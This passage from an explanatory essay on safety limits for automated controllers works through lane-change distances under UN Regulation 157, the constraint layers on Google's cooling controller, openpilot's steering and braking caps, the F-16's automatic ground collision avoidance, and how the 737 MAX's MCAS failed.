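where v_rel is the difference in speed in metres per second. This is again a stopping calculation, with braking at 6 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.35 seconds. If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, it must cut in at least 11.8 metres ahead. It must also hold its speed, and its sideways movement must be visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. As in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the system is not expected to prevent every collision that another driver could cause.

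For lane changes, the regulation requires the system to account for vehicles it can't detect. If the lane behind appears empty, the system must assume that a vehicle is approaching from exactly the edge of its sensor range, at 30 kilometres per hour above the limit or 160 kilometres per hour, whichever is lower. The lane change must not force the approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, starting 0.4 seconds into the manoeuvre, or to come within one second of the car.

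Suppose the car drives at 100 kilometres per hour on a road with a limit of 130. The imagined vehicle approaches from behind at 160, which is 16.7 metres per second faster than the car. It gains 6.7 metres on the car before it brakes and 46.3 metres while braking. One second's travel at the car's speed adds 27.8 metres. The car therefore needs a rear detection range of about 81 metres before it may change lanes.

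### Where the system may drive at all

Under this regulation, automated lane keeping is meant for roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Even a car with perfect sensors may not use it on a village street. These road requirements are part of the system's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is designed to operate. DGITM (2022), a French government document, quotes a widely used definition that includes the environment, geography, time of day and traffic.

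The domain acts as a discrete limit. The driver can activate the system if every condition holds, and otherwise it stays off. Some conditions, such as the type of road, are matters of permission, while others depend on the car's capability. For example, the regulation allows speeds above 60 kilometres per hour only if the car can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place in an emergency.

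Conditions can change during the drive, so refusing activation isn't enough. Heavy rain, for example, is what supervisory control theory calls an uncontrollable event, because no filter can prevent it. The regulation therefore requires the system to ask the driver to take over and, if the driver doesn't respond, to perform a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, such as stopping in the lane or on the hard shoulder. If the permitted conditions end at a known place, such as a motorway exit, the system has to issue the request in advance.

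According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), an amendment adopted in June 2025 restricts ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle. A car whose rear sensors reach only 60 metres could fail the calculation above on a fast road, so a list of suitable roads would have to account for that range.

### A global rule with fewer fixed numbers

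In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forthcoming regulations cover systems that perform the whole driving task, not only lane keeping, and require them to drive at least as well as a competent human.

One of the two regulations, UN Regulation No. 185, isn't yet in force. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. The regulation will become binding unless more than a fifth of them do, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Countries outside this approval system, including the United States, can use a parallel text. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and can decline if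 it gives a reason.

In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one of the chairs of the group that drafted Regulation 185 describes it as relying less on fixed tests with pass marks and more on how the manufacturer manages safety, on monitoring after sale, and on a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. China has its own mandatory national standard, which GlobalAutoRegs reports will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

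A safety case can cover city streets, where no short table of speeds and distances would be adequate. But outsiders can't easily check a safety case, whereas anyone can recalculate the table in Regulation 157 and notice that the reaction time drops to half a second. Under the new rule, the equivalent numbers may appear only in documents that the manufacturer shows to the authorities. The two approaches could work together if manufacturers had to state the assumed braking, delay and detection range in their safety cases.

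### A neural network in charge of cooling

Few learned controllers have a published operating record. One of the best-known is the system that cools Google's data centres. At first, it only made recommendations to the operators. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that these recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by about 40%. Google then let the system control the equipment directly.

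*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the restrictions on a learned controller that cools data centres. Every five minutes, the controller reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The controller discards low-confidence actions, checks the best remaining one against the operators' list of constraints, and sends it to the data centre. There, a separate local control system checks the action against its own constraints before carrying it out.

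If the constraints are violated anyway, the system switches to a neutral state. Operators can also exit AI control at any time, which returns the plant to conventional rules. The transfer is gradual to prevent sudden changes in the equipment.

The confidence test is the weakest of these barriers on its own, because it depends on the learned system's estimate of its own reliability. A bad action would pass if the network rated it with high confidence. The local check is more independent and still works if the cloud system sends a bad command. Cooling also tolerates errors better than driving does, because decisions come five minutes apart and an established fallback can run the plant indefinitely, advantages the warehouse robot lacks.

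Gamble and Gao report average energy savings of about 30%, up from 12% when direct control began nine months earlier. They deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accept that this reduces the savings. The difference between 40% and 30% doesn't measure this reduction, since the figures come from different periods and possibly different sites.

These figures measure only savings. Gamble and Gao say that the system operates safely, but they don't report how often the local check rejected an action, how often the plant fell back to conventional control, or whether a constraint was ever violated. Without this information, readers can't tell whether the restrictions prevented accidents or the network rarely proposed anything dangerous.

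### Steering limits in openpilot

openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai. A neural network plans the car's path from camera images, but the driver must keep watching the road. Separate safety code, running on a microcontroller between the software and the car, checks every command to steer, accelerate or brake before the car receives it.

The openpilot safety code applies both kinds of limit. It keeps a state recording whether the driver has engaged the system. If the driver presses the brake pedal or the cancel button, the state changes and the code blocks further commands, whatever the network outputs. While the system is engaged, the code limits the size of each command and how quickly steering can change. On many supported cars, the system can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and brake at up to 3.5. According to the company's safety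 documentation, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways at the maximum steering command.

These limits are meant to give the driver time to correct a mistake. They don't define a control-invariant set, because they are calculated without the distance to any obstacle. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 129 metres to stop at 3.5 metres per second squared. If a queue of stationary traffic comes into view at 80 metres, openpilot's own braking would leave the car moving at about 18 metres per second when it reached the queue. The driver or the car's emergency braking would have to prevent a collision.

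A higher braking limit would help in that case but make false alarms more dangerous. If the network misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle, one second of braking at 3.5 metres per second squared slows the car by only 3.5 metres per second, which gives a following driver a reasonable chance to react. At 8 metres per second squared, the risk of a rear-end collision would be much greater.

The arrangement makes an attentive driver part of the safety system. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.85 metres on each side, so a bad steering command can take it out of the lane in less than 0.9 seconds. A driver looking at a phone may not respond in time, so openpilot also monitors the driver with a camera. Regulation 157, by contrast, requires the car to be able to stop by itself, because the driver doesn't have to supervise each movement.

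Distance driven is weak evidence of how well openpilot's limits work, since drivers also prevent crashes. A more useful record would include how often the safety code blocked a command and what the car would have done if the command had gone through.

### Pulling up at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) of the F-16 fighter is an example of run-time assurance with a much longer record, although it overrides a human pilot instead of a learned controller. It uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map to predict the aircraft's path. According to Edwards Air Force Base, it takes over the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the ground is no longer a threat. The pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time.

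Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. According to another page from Edwards Air Force Base, the system's designers made sure it wouldn't interfere with low-level flights or attacks on ground targets. They could do this because an automatic system can wait longer before acting than one that relies on the pilot's reaction.

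For example, suppose an F-16 dives at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, and takes one second to roll upright. It loses 100 metres of height during the roll and roughly another 130 metres while pulling out of the dive at five times the force of gravity. The system can therefore start the recovery as low as about 230 metres above flat ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and position. A warning that gave the pilot two seconds to respond would have to sound 200 metres higher, where many intentional dives would trigger it.

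Air Combat Command reports that testers made 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures before the Air Force introduced the system. If these recoveries were independent and typical of operations, the 3/n formula would put the failure rate below about 0.18%. But each flight averaged about 16 recoveries, presumably often in similar conditions, so they are weaker evidence than 1,670 recoveries on separate flights would be.

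The number of saved aircraft has risen since then. Air Combat Command had counted four saves by 2016, when more than 600 F-16s had the software. Air Force Research Laboratory's later page, *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The laboratory's undated page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives the highest official count, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system, but gives no newer total.

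This is strong evidence that the restriction can prevent accidents in real operation, because a pilot who has lost consciousness in a dive will almost certainly hit the ground unless something else pulls the aircraft up. But a count of successes doesn't show how often the system fails, so the laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such accidents needs more support.

### What the totals leave out

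To estimate the benefit of Auto GCAS, one would compare ground collisions per flight hour in similar aircraft with and without it. The total number of saves doesn't provide this comparison. Air Combat Command notes that the software needed compatible digital computers, so the aircraft without it were often different models and may have flown different missions.

Google's comparison has a similar problem. Gamble and Gao compare energy use with past performance at the same facilities, but the weather, the servers and the operators' habits could all have changed since then. Running the learned controller and the conventional one in alternate weeks would give a fairer estimate of the learned controller's effect on energy use.

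Reporting can also be selective. The Air Force Research Laboratory helped to develop Auto GCAS, and Gamble and Gao worked on the cooling system, so both had reasons to publicise successes. Their figures may be correct, but if a filter saved 11 aircraft and its needless interventions caused two crashes, a list of saves would show only the 11. A full record would also include needless interventions, missed dangers and the hours when people had switched the system off.

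Regulation 157 requires each vehicle to store the date and time whenever the system is activated or deactivated, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Investigators could use these entries to calculate hours of use and the rates of takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres and collisions. However, national law determines who may read the data, so storing it doesn't ensure that anyone publishes the results.

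Even a complete record for Auto GCAS would not apply directly to learned controllers. Pilots try to avoid the ground and rarely rely on the system to pull them up. A learned controller trained with the filter in place might come to rely on it. It could then reach the limit thousands of times more often than a pilot does, so rare faults in the filter would matter much more.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

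Accident investigations provide information that a list of successes can't. Two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed after an automatic function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The function, called MCAS, was software with no learned component. It was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when the nose was very high. It used the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high while the pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose.

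Although the aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, MCAS used only one at a time. Indonesia's transport safety committee found in its final report (2019) that the left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. The preliminary report on the Ethiopian accident (2019) gives readings of 74.5 degrees on the left and 15.3 on the right. Comparing the two sensors would have revealed the fault in either case. The Indonesian investigators listed reliance on a single sensor among the contributing factors in the Lion Air accident.

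MCAS was limited to moving the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees per activation. But when the pilots used the electric switches on the control column to move the stabiliser back, MCAS reset. If the reading was still too high five seconds later, it could move the stabiliser by another 2.5 degrees.

If the pilots reverse only 1.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser ends each cycle 1 degree further nose-down. After four cycles it has moved 4 degrees, even though every activation stayed within the limit. This is the same mistake as checking only the warehouse robot's next step. A limit on each action keeps the machine in a safe state only if it also accounts for the effects of earlier actions.

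On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain countered it for several minutes, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter and no longer enough.

Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots as the fallback, assuming that they would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to unintended stabiliser movement without simulating the sensor fault that could cause it. In the accidents, the false sensor reading also set off control column vibration and warnings about speed and altitude, which made the real problem harder to identify.

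The US Federal Aviation Administration approved a redesigned version of MCAS in November 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts down if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can never move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column. The sensor readings on either accident aircraft would have disabled the new version. Shutting down is an acceptable fallback because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS.
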